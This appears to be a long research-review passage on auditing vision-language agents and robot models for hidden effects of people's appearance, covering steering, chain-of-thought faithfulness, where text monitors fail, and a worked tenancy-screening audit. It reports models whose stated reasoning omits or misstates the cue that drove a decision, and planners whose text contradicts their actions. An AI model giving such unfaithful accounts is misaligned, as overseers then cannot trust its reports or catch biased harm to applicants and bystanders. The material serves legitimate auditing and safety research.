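Information about the child beside the table has to pass through the encoder and the language model to reach the home robot's action head. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers usually freeze the encoder during robot training or change it only slightly. The encoder will therefore probably keep the human concepts it represented before this training.

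In many robots, the language model also receives readings of the arm's position. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes how the link between the language model and the action head differs between models. In π0.5, the action head reads the language model's vectors at every layer, so information about the child that fades in later layers could still affect the arm. In SmolVLA, a much smaller robot model, the action head alternates between layers that read from the language model and layers that process only the planned movements.

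Many action heads predict a series of movements from one image. If a child steps forward during that series, the robot can't respond until it processes a new image.

### How three robot models responded to danger

*Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, October 2026) measured all three stages. Vo and Phung gave robot models AI-generated videos in which a robot causes harm at home, for example by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. They used 1,200 five-second videos from the RoboShackles collection and 306 from HomeSafe-Bench. RoboShackles has 200 videos in each of six categories, including "hand" and "human".

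Vo and Phung tested VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, each in two versions fine-tuned for different simulated tasks, which made six set-ups. Each model received frames one at a time, about a tenth of a second apart, with the instruction "complete the household task".

To score the models' internal responses, the researchers measured how unusual each change in the vectors was. They called this "transition surprise". For a frame at time t and the previous frame at time t′, they calculated

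δ = (h(t) − h(t′)) / (t − t′)

Q = √[ Σⱼ (δⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² ]

Here h is the model's vector for a frame, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are the average and variance of entry j's rate of change in calm frames, which come before any harm is visible. The calm frames came from other videos, so no video served as its own baseline. (The study also adds a small constant to each variance, which stops Q from becoming huge when a variance is close to zero.)

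Suppose a vector has two entries whose changes in calm frames average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A change of (3, 4) then gives Q = √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. A high Q means the vector changed unusually, which doesn't show that the model recognised danger.

Q rose in the encoder and the language model as the harm approached, and peaked when the harm became visible. This happened in all six set-ups and with both collections of videos. The action head responded less.

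However, an accident also changes much of what is on screen, and generated videos tend to drift away from their first image. Vo and Phung therefore compared each frame with calm frames from the same second of other videos. In HomeSafe-Bench, the rise before the harm disappeared but the peak remained. In RoboShackles, the rise remained, but the movement of objects on screen followed the same pattern.

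They then compared frames with similar amounts of object movement and other visual change, such as spreading flames. This reduced the difference in the encoder and language model to about a third of its original size, so most of the apparent response to danger was a response to visual change. The exception was GR00T N1.7, whose language model's vectors were still significantly unusual after the harm when the researchers matched time, visual change and category of danger together.

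Vo and Phung also measured whether each model's first movement went towards the danger. They recreated the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and calculated

R = (distance to danger before − distance to danger after) / distance the gripper moved

R is 1 for a movement directly towards the danger and −1 for one directly away from it. A gripper that starts 40 cm from a fire, moves 5 cm and ends 36 cm away scores 0.8. In RoboShackles, all three models mostly moved towards the danger. In HomeSafe-Bench, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA also mostly moved towards it, while X-VLA moved towards it, away from it and sideways about equally often.

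The researchers didn't measure the direction of movement in calm frames, so the result can't show that danger had no effect. A gripper might move towards a spilled drink because the cup it is meant to pick up is there. An auditor could test this by editing the danger out of a frame and comparing the robot's movements in the two versions.

The study also gives little evidence about movement near an injured person. Vo and Phung could reliably recreate the positions in only 815 of 2,157 RoboShackles frames and 166 of 399 HomeSafe-Bench frames, and excluding the rest removed most of the frames in the "human" category. The models lacked the wrist-camera picture they would normally have, and two of them also lacked a reading of the arm's position. The encoder scores came from vectors averaged over the whole image, so a hand entering one corner might hardly have changed them.

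### Instructions and people that make little difference

Robots can also encode information about their instructions without acting on it. Grant and colleagues gave five robot models different kinds of prompt, including the correct instruction, an empty prompt and an instruction that named the wrong object. A linear probe on the later layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy, yet the models often did the same task regardless. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts.

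The 99% figure is for the kind of prompt, so it doesn't show that the vectors linked the instruction to the right object. The models depended on the instruction when the scene left the goal unclear. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks that all used the same scene. It fell less, from 91.0% to 31.6%, on tasks where the objects made the goal clearer.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested the object more directly by changing the instruction. The models' vectors contained recoverable information about the new target, but the robots often still went for the original object. A robot could similarly represent a child and still follow its usual path, although neither study tested this.

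This may be partly because a robot's action head represents places more than objects. Grant and colleagues recorded activity in π0.5's action head during one task and copied it back in during another. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts, even though the camera showed a different scene. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm after the recording. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with the copied activity, but went to the new position without it, so the robot normally used the camera to find the object.

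Su, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, give the most direct report about people in view. They ran robot models on a soft, flexible arm and a standard rigid one while people moved freely in front of the camera. They report that this did not affect performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, but they don't give the number of trials. They call this robustness, which is reasonable for someone walking past at a distance. But they judged performance by whether the robot finished its task, so Robot A from the example above could score as well as Robot B.

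In another task, the robot fed a person a marshmallow. The person stayed in roughly the same place in all 20 training demonstrations, so the robot could have learned to move to that place without finding the person's mouth. Moving the person between trials would test this.

Success rates can hide other dangers too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for problems such as excessive force and knocking into nearby objects. Among 15 tabletop models that succeeded more than 90% of the time, 18–28% of attempts were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

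### Steering robots through internal features

For a robot to act on a human concept that should make no difference, changes in its internal vectors have to be able to change its movements. Several studies have shown that they can. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots with neurons in the language model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron i multiplies a fixed vector wᵢ by its activity aᵢ, and the layer adds up the results:

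output = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ

The team checked which words each wᵢ made more likely, grouped the neurons by the meaning of those words, such as "fast" or "slow", and set a group's activity to a fixed value. In simulations with OpenVLA, activating the "fast" neurons moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" ones.

On a physical arm, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. The speed results came from steered movements that the model predicted while the arm carried out the unsteered ones, so they don't show how the robot would behave if it actually slowed down.

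Häon and colleagues also found that about the same share of neurons had a recognisable meaning before and after robot training, even though the trained model outputs only movements. Neurons for human concepts could therefore remain after robot training.

In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (November 2026), Tcheng and Zhu found that this kind of steering can be unreliable. They activated 20 "up" neurons in a later version of OpenVLA to try to make it carry objects higher. The carrying height didn't consistently rise, and average success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%. At twice the strength, success fell to 2%.

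Training an update to the model's weights with only 256 adjustable numbers had a much larger effect. On the two training tasks, it raised the carrying height by about 120 mm and 135 mm, with a success rate of 92%. Success on the eight other tasks fell to 24%, although scaling down a similar update recovered most of the loss and kept half of the extra height. A small amount of further training can change how a robot moves without much effect on its success at the tasks it practised, so an auditor should repeat tests around people after each update.

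### What happens when researchers remove one feature

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used a robot's behaviour to choose which features to test. They found key moments in the gripper's path, such as a grasp or a release, and ranked features by how closely their activity changed at those moments. They then removed the top features one at a time. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with results for one layer from each part of π0.5:

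| Part of the model | No feature removed | Event-related feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 language model, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action head, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

If an auditor removed a "child" feature from π0.5's language model and the robot's behavior didn't change, the robot might still be using information about the child from other features. In the action head, removing features chosen only for high average activity also brought success close to zero, so a collapse there is weak evidence of what a feature represents.

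Smaller changes were more informative. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-head feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and succeeded in all 30 trials. Another feature, tested on a different task, raised the bowl by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. In principle, a feature representing a personal trait could similarly change the arm's path while the robot still finished every task.

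The search starts from changes in the gripper's path, so it would miss some features that matter for an audit. For example, if someone walks into view and the robot doesn't react, the method records no event.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) changed which object a robot picked up. Its method gives each feature several directions, rather than the one direction used in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so a single feature can represent both that something is a container and which kind of container it is.

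The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then changed an average of 2.3 features on the word for that object. The robot went for a different object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. With features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, it went for a different object in 88.3% of trials and put it in the basket in 75.0%. Changing features on image patches, which is closer to changing the visual tokens for a person, also redirected the robot's predicted movements. In that test, the researchers measured only the first planned movements, so they don't know whether the effect would last through a whole task.

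None of the features these studies steered or described concerned people. Grant and colleagues found 79 concepts, all related to motion, objects or space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* shows features for objects, robot parts, the robot's position and recovery from a failed grasp. This is weak evidence that robots lack concepts related to people, because the researchers were mostly looking for features involved in handling objects. An auditor would need recordings with people in view to look for features related to people. It is still unknown whether a feature for apparent age or race would affect the arm.

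### Tests of how robots respond to appearance

In the best-known experiment, *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022, cited in *Designing Robot Identity*, 2024), researchers put photos of faces on blocks and gave a simulated CLIP-based robot commands such as putting "the criminal block" in a box. A face can't show whether someone is a criminal, so the robot should have left the blocks alone. It often picked one anyway, and its choices reflected stereotypes about race and gender. The experiment shows that associations in an encoder trained on captions can affect which object a robot chooses. But the commands required a judgement about the faces, and the robot had no large language model between its encoder and its arm, so current robots may behave differently.

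In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), researchers asked GPT-3.5 which facial expression a robot should show to different people. The model suggested sadness for people described as blind, mute, paralysed, amputees or Palestinian, and happiness or surprise for everyone else. GPT-3.5 was given only written descriptions, so the result is not evidence about visual encoders, and the model is now very old.

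*RoboView-Bias* (2025) tested robots with cameras, but varied the colour of objects rather than the appearance of people. In the most biased of the three systems, a vision-language model planned the task and described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block". Whether it mentioned the colour affected how well the later stages worked. Similarly, a planner that called one person "a woman" and another "a person" could make a robot treat them differently.

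*Humanoid Factors* (2026), which proposes design principles for humanoid robots, calls separate results for different demographic groups "essential, not optional". However, there seems to be no published test of a current vision-language-action model that changes only a person's appearance and measures the effect on the robot's movement.

Researchers could test whether a person's appearance changes what a robot does by adapting *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that includes tasks in which a robot arm works near a simulated person. They could run each scene several times with figures that differ only in skin colour, apparent age or use of a mobility aid, and record the arm's speed and its smallest distance from the figure. The figures should have the same size and pose, unless size is the trait being tested.

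The test also needs runs with no person present. Robot A leaves the same gap for every group, so comparing only the groups would make it look fair. The runs without a person would show that it treats the groups equally only because it ignores everyone.

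## What monitors that read text can miss

A text monitor can detect the effect of a person's appearance only if the effect shows up in the agent's chain of thought or action log. The home robot may write no text, and then the monitor couldn't tell that the arm had passed closer to a Black visitor than to a White one.

The support agent does write text that a monitor can read, but the text may leave out the visual cue that affected its decision. It might write "This case needs a supervisor" and escalate a refund that it would have approved if the customer had looked younger in the photo. It might also give another reason, such as "The order history looks unusual", even though it approves refunds for customers with the same order history and a different face.

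A monitor can detect when text or a reason is missing, but a false reason is harder to catch because it reads like a true one. A developer who requires a reason for every action may get more false reasons. A stated reason can also be true but incomplete, for example if the order history and the photo both affected the decision and the agent mentions only one.

### How often models mention a visual cue

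Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared what influenced 12 vision-language models with what the models wrote. Their main test had 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. Each object had a coloured box around it. For visual cues, they thickened one of the boxes, swapped the objects' left-right positions or wrote a hint in the image. For textual cues, they put a hint in the question, marked one answer with asterisks or reordered the answers.

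Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The size of the bias is

accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer − accuracy when it favours the wrong one

Suppose a model gets 80 of the 100 questions right when the thick box is around the right object, and 60 when it is around the wrong one. The gap is 20 points. To check that a gap wasn't due to chance, the team used McNemar's test:

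χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of questions the model got right only with the helpful cue, and b is the number it got right only with the misleading one. If a is 25 and b is 5, χ² is about 13.3. The team examined the reasoning only when χ² was above 3.84, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

GPT-4.1 then classified the reasoning as "relied" if it gave the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer, "discarded" if it mentioned the cue without using it, and "unmentioned" otherwise. The team counted only questions on which the misleading cue had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so reasoning that didn't mention the cue omitted something that had changed the answer.

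The models mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the objects' left-right positions, even when these had changed the answer.

Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its reasoning leads to a right answer, mentioned cues far more often than the other models in the study and had smaller accuracy gaps. The other models, including two that had learned to imitate written reasoning, almost never gave a cue as a reason. Many current agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, so their reasoning is probably more informative than that of most models studied.

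### Gender and hair colour

Balasubramanian and colleagues also had the models decide whether celebrities in CelebA's photos had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in this dataset, so a model could use gender as a shortcut. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for non-blond women and blond men.

For comparison, the models also had to tell water birds from land birds in photos where the background could mislead them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five models, and how often their reasoning gave gender or the background as a reason:

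| Model | Hair, shortcut right | Hair, shortcut wrong | Gave gender as a reason | Birds, shortcut right | Birds, shortcut wrong | Gave background as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92 | 82 | 0 | 98 | 75 | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 94 | 88 | 0 | 97 | 49 | 41 |
| QVQ-72B | 93 | 85 | 1 | 96 | 62 | 88 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 86 | 0 | 96 | 85 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 87 | 0 | 97 | 90 | 70 |

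None of the 12 models gave gender as a reason more than 1% of the time, though many mentioned it in passing. They gave the background as a reason 41–94% of the time. The last three models in the table were all trained with reinforcement learning, so the advantage of that training didn't extend to gender.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A model would then be more likely to mention a lake when identifying a bird than a person's gender when judging hair colour, because the lake is a more sensible clue. If this hypothesis is right, the traits an auditor worries about most are among the least likely to appear in an agent's reasoning.

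However, the contrast with the birds may exaggerate the problem. The accuracy gap was at most ten points for hair colour but as large as 64 points for birds. Gender may therefore have changed few of the answers about hair, in which case most of the reasoning that didn't mention it was accurate. The groups also contained different photos, so blond men's hair may have been harder to judge. Testing images that differed only in gender would show how much of the gap gender caused.

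Models in another study had to explain judgements that a face can't support. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) gave five small open models 420 cropped photos of faces. The models had to choose each person's occupation from a list of 32, which included "criminal", and explain the choice.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B generated explanations that gave smiling as a reason to label a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. A monitor that read either explanation alone would probably not flag gender as a possible influence. Desai and colleagues infer that the models may have used visual cues missing from their explanations. The smiling example fits this inference but doesn't prove it, because the photos showed different people and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing only gender.

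### When one cue hides another

An explanation can also name one influence and leave out another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes where it had correctly named a shape's colour without any cue. When they added marks that pointed to a wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 44 scenes and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those.

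They then added text that recommended the same wrong answer. Errors rose to 49, but the model's explanations now mentioned at least one cue in 43 of those cases. An auditor who only counted mentions would have thought that the model had improved. Of those 43 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text, 3 only the marks and 5 both. Similarly, if the support agent wrote that a customer's message sounded angry, a monitor might accept that explanation and miss the effect of an angry-looking photo beside the message.

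The results for newer models are mixed. Qwen3.5-9B followed the image marks in only 8 of 48 scenes and mentioned them in 6 of those. In a small test with both kinds of cue, GPT-6 Luna gave the wrong answer that the cues recommended on 19 of 22 questions comparing pictures, and never mentioned a cue. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues in 20 of 42 shape scenes and mentioned at least one every time. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did different tasks, so we can't use these numbers to rank them.

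Rahimiakbar and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-VL to describe its evidence and mention any cues. In 40 shape scenes with both cues, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still got 39 scenes wrong. A prompt like this may help a monitor without improving the agent's decisions.

### Telling image from text

Even a monitor that reads a model's full reasoning may be unable to tell whether an answer came from the image or the text. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how 18 models reason and tested a monitor on four of them. They used maths problems that appeared entirely in an image, then added a line of text recommending a wrong answer. One version attributed the answer to a Stanford professor.

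The monitor was another model, which read the reasoning and answered one of two questions: whether a hint had influenced the answer, or whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image. Its score combines how many influenced and how many uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies. Random guessing scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

For the two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, the monitor did better when it was told to look for a hint. Otherwise, it often mistook fluent reasoning that followed the text for reasoning based on the image. The two older Qwen2.5-VL models mentioned the hints less often, but their shorter reasoning contradicted the image in ways that helped the monitor. A deployed monitor usually won't be told which cue to look for, so it faces the harder task, often with models trained to reason.

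The planted hints were text, so the study didn't test whether a monitor could detect the influence of a face. The study also put hints in the image, with mostly similar results, but these were still written words. A face's influence could be harder to detect because a face gives the model no sentence to repeat.

Computer-use agents can also write an accurate plan and then click the wrong thing. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that name the right target in their reasoning but miss it when they click. *MobiFlow* (2026) reports that phone agents sometimes continue as if a new page had opened when it hadn't. If the support agent writes "approve Maria's refund" but clicks the button beside another customer's photo, a monitor has to compare the click's coordinates with the screen to catch the mistake.

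### When a robot's movement doesn't match its plan

Some robot models write a plan before they move, which a text monitor can check. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one to write a short plan for each stage of a task. In simulated tasks like those in its training data, the plans were reliably correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the robot planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese, an error that a monitor reading only the plan would have missed.

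The researchers then added a check on the robot's movements. The robot generates up to ten possible sequences, a simulator predicts the result of each, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, the robot using this check succeeded in 45% of attempts, more than 17 percentage points above the next best method.

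The check added a delay of about a third of a second, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudged fine contact between the gripper and an object. All the tests were in simulation, and a physical robot would need another way to predict the results of its movements. GPT-4o also received only the first image, the predicted last image and the plan, so it would approve a movement that swept the arm past a child's face and still put the cup in the right place.

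In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested whether better movements come with better reasoning by comparing the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, a human annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether it matched the scene. The researchers also measured how far each planned path was from an expert driver's.

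Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Steering improved most reliably when the reasoning also improved, so steering and reasoning were loosely related. These groups were small, and the result doesn't show exactly when a monitor can trust the text.

The team also used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of scenes and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate, with the reasoning explaining the movement, in only 4.6%. When a cyclist appeared in the road, the model's reasoning text included a plan to yield, but the vehicle's path steered without slowing down. Another planner's text called for slowing down, but its path sped up.

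### Showing the monitor the image

A monitor with the camera image and the planned path could catch both mistakes. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, to do this. It checks whether the description matches the image, whether the description supports the stated justification, and whether the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path are consistent.

Pinocchio's overall balanced accuracy was 87%, measured against labels from Gemini. It did worst on whether the description matched the image (81%) and whether the description supported the justification (78%). These checks depend most on understanding the scene, so giving a monitor the image doesn't ensure that it will interpret the image correctly.

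Foutter and colleagues also used Pinocchio's scores to train a planner. On ordinary driving scenes, 61.4% of its outputs passed all the checks when Gemini judged them, compared with 43.4% for a planner trained only to follow the expert's path. On the added hazards, the new planner's reasoning and path both responded in 7.6% of scenes. They describe this as 1.6 times the rate for Alpamayo, but the difference is about five scenes against three. They acknowledge that a planner could write reasoning that matches its movements without using that reasoning to choose them.

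The same limit applies to the support agent. A monitor with the screenshot could detect that the customer looks old, but not whether that affected the agent's decision. The monitor also has its own visual encoder, which may share the agent's associations. If both models link angry faces with danger, the monitor may rate the agent's suspicion as reasonable. Giving the monitor screenshots also exposes customers' photos to another system.

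The monitor should get the original image, even if the agent includes parts of it in its reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that the visual evidence in models' reasoning was often irrelevant and insufficient to support the answer. The monitor should also check individual statements about the image, because *Journey Before Destination* (2025) found that a correct answer can follow reasoning that doesn't match the image.

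### Having a second model describe the image

A developer could instead have a second model describe each image for the text monitor. The closest evidence comes from *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had seven models play characters in 240 social scenes based on the television series *Friends*. The models described the images in words before acting in one condition and received the images directly in the other.

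One task was to adapt to other characters' words, expressions and posture. The models averaged 49.6 out of 100 on this task when they described the images first and 31.2 when they didn't. On the other three tasks, the two conditions differed by less than two points. Models given neither images nor descriptions adapted to others less well than models in either condition, so the visual information was useful.

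Describing the images helped more when the descriptions were better. Human raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions an average of 2.94 out of 3, and describing the images raised its score by about 38 points. Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions averaged 2.09, and its score rose by only about 6 points. Its descriptions of group pictures averaged 1.20, so descriptions of crowded rooms and pages with several profile photos may also be poor.

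Wan and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor might also make better use of a description than of the image, but the researchers tested only agents. Each model wrote its own descriptions of the images, which were synthetic, and other models scored most of the results.

A description can also omit the trait that mattered. "A customer in a blue shirt" leaves out apparent age, so the developer should ask the second model about a fixed list of traits. For emotions, that model should describe the expression, such as lowered eyebrows, without inferring what the person feels. It should get the image at the agent's resolution, or it may report details that the agent never received.

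### Comparing actions over many cases

An auditor can also look for patterns in what the agent does, regardless of what it writes. Suppose the support agent approves refunds for 300 of 500 older-looking customers and 350 of 500 younger-looking ones. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 1,000 such comparisons. A monitor that read the explanations for all 350 refusals could find each one plausible and miss the pattern.

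The auditor needs the photos, or labels made from them, to sort the customers by apparent age. The difference could also come from the orders themselves, if older customers tend to return different products. Matched-image tests avoid this problem.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, combined this kind of comparison with a check of the written reasoning. They used 5,307 pairs of images, one of which had an object removed, and asked eight models the same question about both. They measured the change in each model's answers as

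d = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If the support agent had an 80% chance of approving a refund with one photo and a 60% chance with another, d would be 0.2.

The researchers then tested whether models mentioned an object more often when removing it had a larger effect. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. It rose to 0.30 and 0.26 when the models answered first and explained afterwards. Asking the agent to explain an action it has already chosen might give a monitor more information, but even these correlations are too low for the monitor to rely on the explanation.

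Editing an image can also change a model's answer even when nothing is removed. In a control test with 500 images, one model that reasoned before answering changed its answer 8.0% of the time when the editor only reproduced the picture, and 13.8% of the time when the editor removed an object. An auditor who edits customers' photos should include the same control.

Comparisons like these need many cases, so they can't stop a robot from injuring the first child it moves towards. To prevent that injury, the monitor needs the camera image and the planned path before the arm moves. A probe on the visual tokens could alert the monitor to a child whom the robot's text doesn't mention.

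## A complete audit, worked through

In this invented case, a letting agency uses a computer-use agent to sort tenancy applications. Each application in the web portal shows the applicant's photo, income, references and a short message. The agent opens the application and enters a score from 0 to 100. The portal rejects applications that score below 40 and ranks the rest. After a complaint about racial discrimination, the agency asks an auditor whether the photos affect the scores. The agent runs on an open model, so the auditor can examine and change its vectors.

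### Which effects to forbid

The auditor first lists the concepts that a photo may carry and decides what each one may affect. For the tenancy agent, an applicant's identity, race, gender, mobility aid, apparent age and apparent emotion must not affect the score. A home-care robot that brings meals and medicine to an older resident needs a separate rule for each concept:

| Concept | What it may or must change | What it must not change |
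|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whose medicine the robot brings | How carefully the robot moves |
| Apparent emotion | Whether the robot pauses to ask if something is wrong | Whether it obeys a request to stop |
| Apparent age | How much room it leaves a small child | Whether it follows an older adult's instructions |
| Mobility aid | Which route it takes | Whether it offers a hot drink |
| Race and gender | Nothing | Distance, speed, waiting time |

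If the agent doesn't need the photo, the agency can remove it from the page before the agent takes a screenshot and end the audit here. This audit continues because the agency also needs to know whether its past rejections were unfair. The robot's maker can't end its audit this way, because the robot needs its camera.

### How many applications the test needs

The auditor decides in advance how large an effect would matter. The agent rejects about 10% of applications, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 13% for one group. With separate applications in each group, the number needed per group is

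n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.10 and 0.13,

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

Most of the variation in this test comes from differences between applications, such as income, that have nothing to do with the photo. Matched pairs remove that variation because the same application appears with both faces. Only the pairs in which the two decisions differ give evidence about the photo. If b is the share of pairs rejected only with one face and c the share rejected only with the other, then

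n ≈ 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

With b = 4% and c = 1%, the difference is still three points, but the auditor needs only about 440 pairs. Matching does not reduce the sample size if the agent's two decisions on the same application are no more alike than its decisions on two unrelated ones. In that case, decisions would differ in about 20% of pairs, and the auditor would need about 1,780 pairs.

### Making the matched photos

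The auditor builds 600 test applications with licensed portraits and uses an image editor to give each portrait a Black and a White version. The auditor can model the editing instructions on those of Chen and colleagues, who told their editor to keep the expression, approximate age, clothing, pose and background, but allowed small changes in hairstyle where needed to fit the new face.

An image editor may not follow such instructions exactly. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) inserted people of different apparent races into 329 photos of places, then asked models where each photo was taken. A second model checked the edited pictures for faults such as extra limbs, and the generator redid any that failed. Pixels outside the inserted person still typically changed by about 25 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 (calculated from the reported average error).

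Adding a person whose apparent race didn't match the region reduced continent-level accuracy by 16–47%. The team's masking experiments showed that background changes and the part of the scene the person covered didn't fully explain this drop. For a portrait, the auditor can avoid most background changes by pasting the original pixels back everywhere except the face. Editing both versions also prevents one group from having all the unedited photos.

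If human raters find one group's photos less natural, or think the two versions have different expressions, the auditor has to make new photos before continuing.

### Probes, unlabelled features and interventions

The auditor trains a probe on the photo's visual tokens and tests it on 400 new people. It identifies the race label correctly 91% of the time, compared with 51% with shuffled labels and 63% without the face. The race label is therefore decodable, mostly from the face. If the probe had done as well without the face, the auditor would have needed photos with more varied clothing and backgrounds. If the probe had scored near 50%, the auditor would have continued the audit at later layers, because the photo could still affect the agent's actions.

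The auditor should run the probe with the agent's real instructions, because some newer encoders take text that steers them towards part of an image. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested probes on such encoders. Demographic traits stayed highly decodable when the text referred to a person, and became less decodable only when it referred to the background. In pictures of four faces, text that referred to one face made that person's traits easier to decode.

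Next, the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on the photo tokens to look for concepts missing from the list. One feature is active when a child appears beside the applicant. The auditor adds this concept to the list and makes matched photos with and without a child. If the search had found nothing new, the auditor would have continued the audit but couldn't have concluded that the list was complete.

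The auditor then tests whether the agent uses the race information. Scores are more sensitive than rejections because they can change without crossing the limit of 40. Across the pairs, applications with a White face score 2.4 points higher on average. Replacing the Black version's photo tokens with those from the White version raises the score by 1.8 points:

ρ = 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75

About three-quarters of the difference therefore passes through those tokens. Erasing the race direction from them reduces the gap from 2.4 points to 0.9, while erasing random directions leaves it at 2.3.

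If ρ had been near zero, the auditor would have checked the page's code for a file name or caption that might reveal the applicant's race. If erasing random directions had reduced the gap just as much, the auditor couldn't have attributed the reduction to the race direction.

### Counting what the agent does

The auditor runs the unmodified agent on all 600 pairs:

| | Rejected with White face | Kept with White face |
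|---|---|---|
| **Rejected with Black face** | 54 | 24 |
| **Kept with Black face** | 6 | 516 |

The agent rejects 78 applications with a Black face (13%) and 60 with a White face (10%). McNemar's test gives (24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 10.8. A value at least this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared 78 of 600 with 60 of 600, they would have got a p-value of about 0.10 and could have missed the effect.

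When the agent processes identical pages twice, its decisions differ in 12 of 600 cases, 6 in each direction. Random variation could account for the six applications it rejected only with a White face, but is unlikely to account for all 24 it rejected only with the other face.

The ranking can also be unfair to applicants whom the agent doesn't reject. If neighbouring applicants' scores are one point apart, an applicant who loses 2.4 points drops two places.

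Testing several traits raises the chance of a false positive. *StylisticBias* (2026), which measured how changes in appearance affected six models, tested 437 combinations of appearance and demographic group. At a 5% significance level, about 22 of these would seem significant by chance even if appearance had no effect. The researchers first averaged all the results for each original face, so that many answers about one face didn't count as independent evidence. They then used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with

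0.05 × k / m

All results up to the last one that meets its limit count as significant. With five traits, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The tenancy audit's p-values are 0.001 for race, 0.012 for a child in the photo, 0.035 for age, 0.20 for gender and 0.61 for emotion. The first two results are significant. The result for age would have been significant in a single test, but here it is above its limit of 0.03.

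If the agent had rejected 15 applications only when they showed a Black face and another 15 only when they showed a White face, the interval would have run from −1.8 to 1.8 points. The auditor could then have reported that a three-point effect was unlikely. If the interval had been much wider, the auditor would have needed more pairs.

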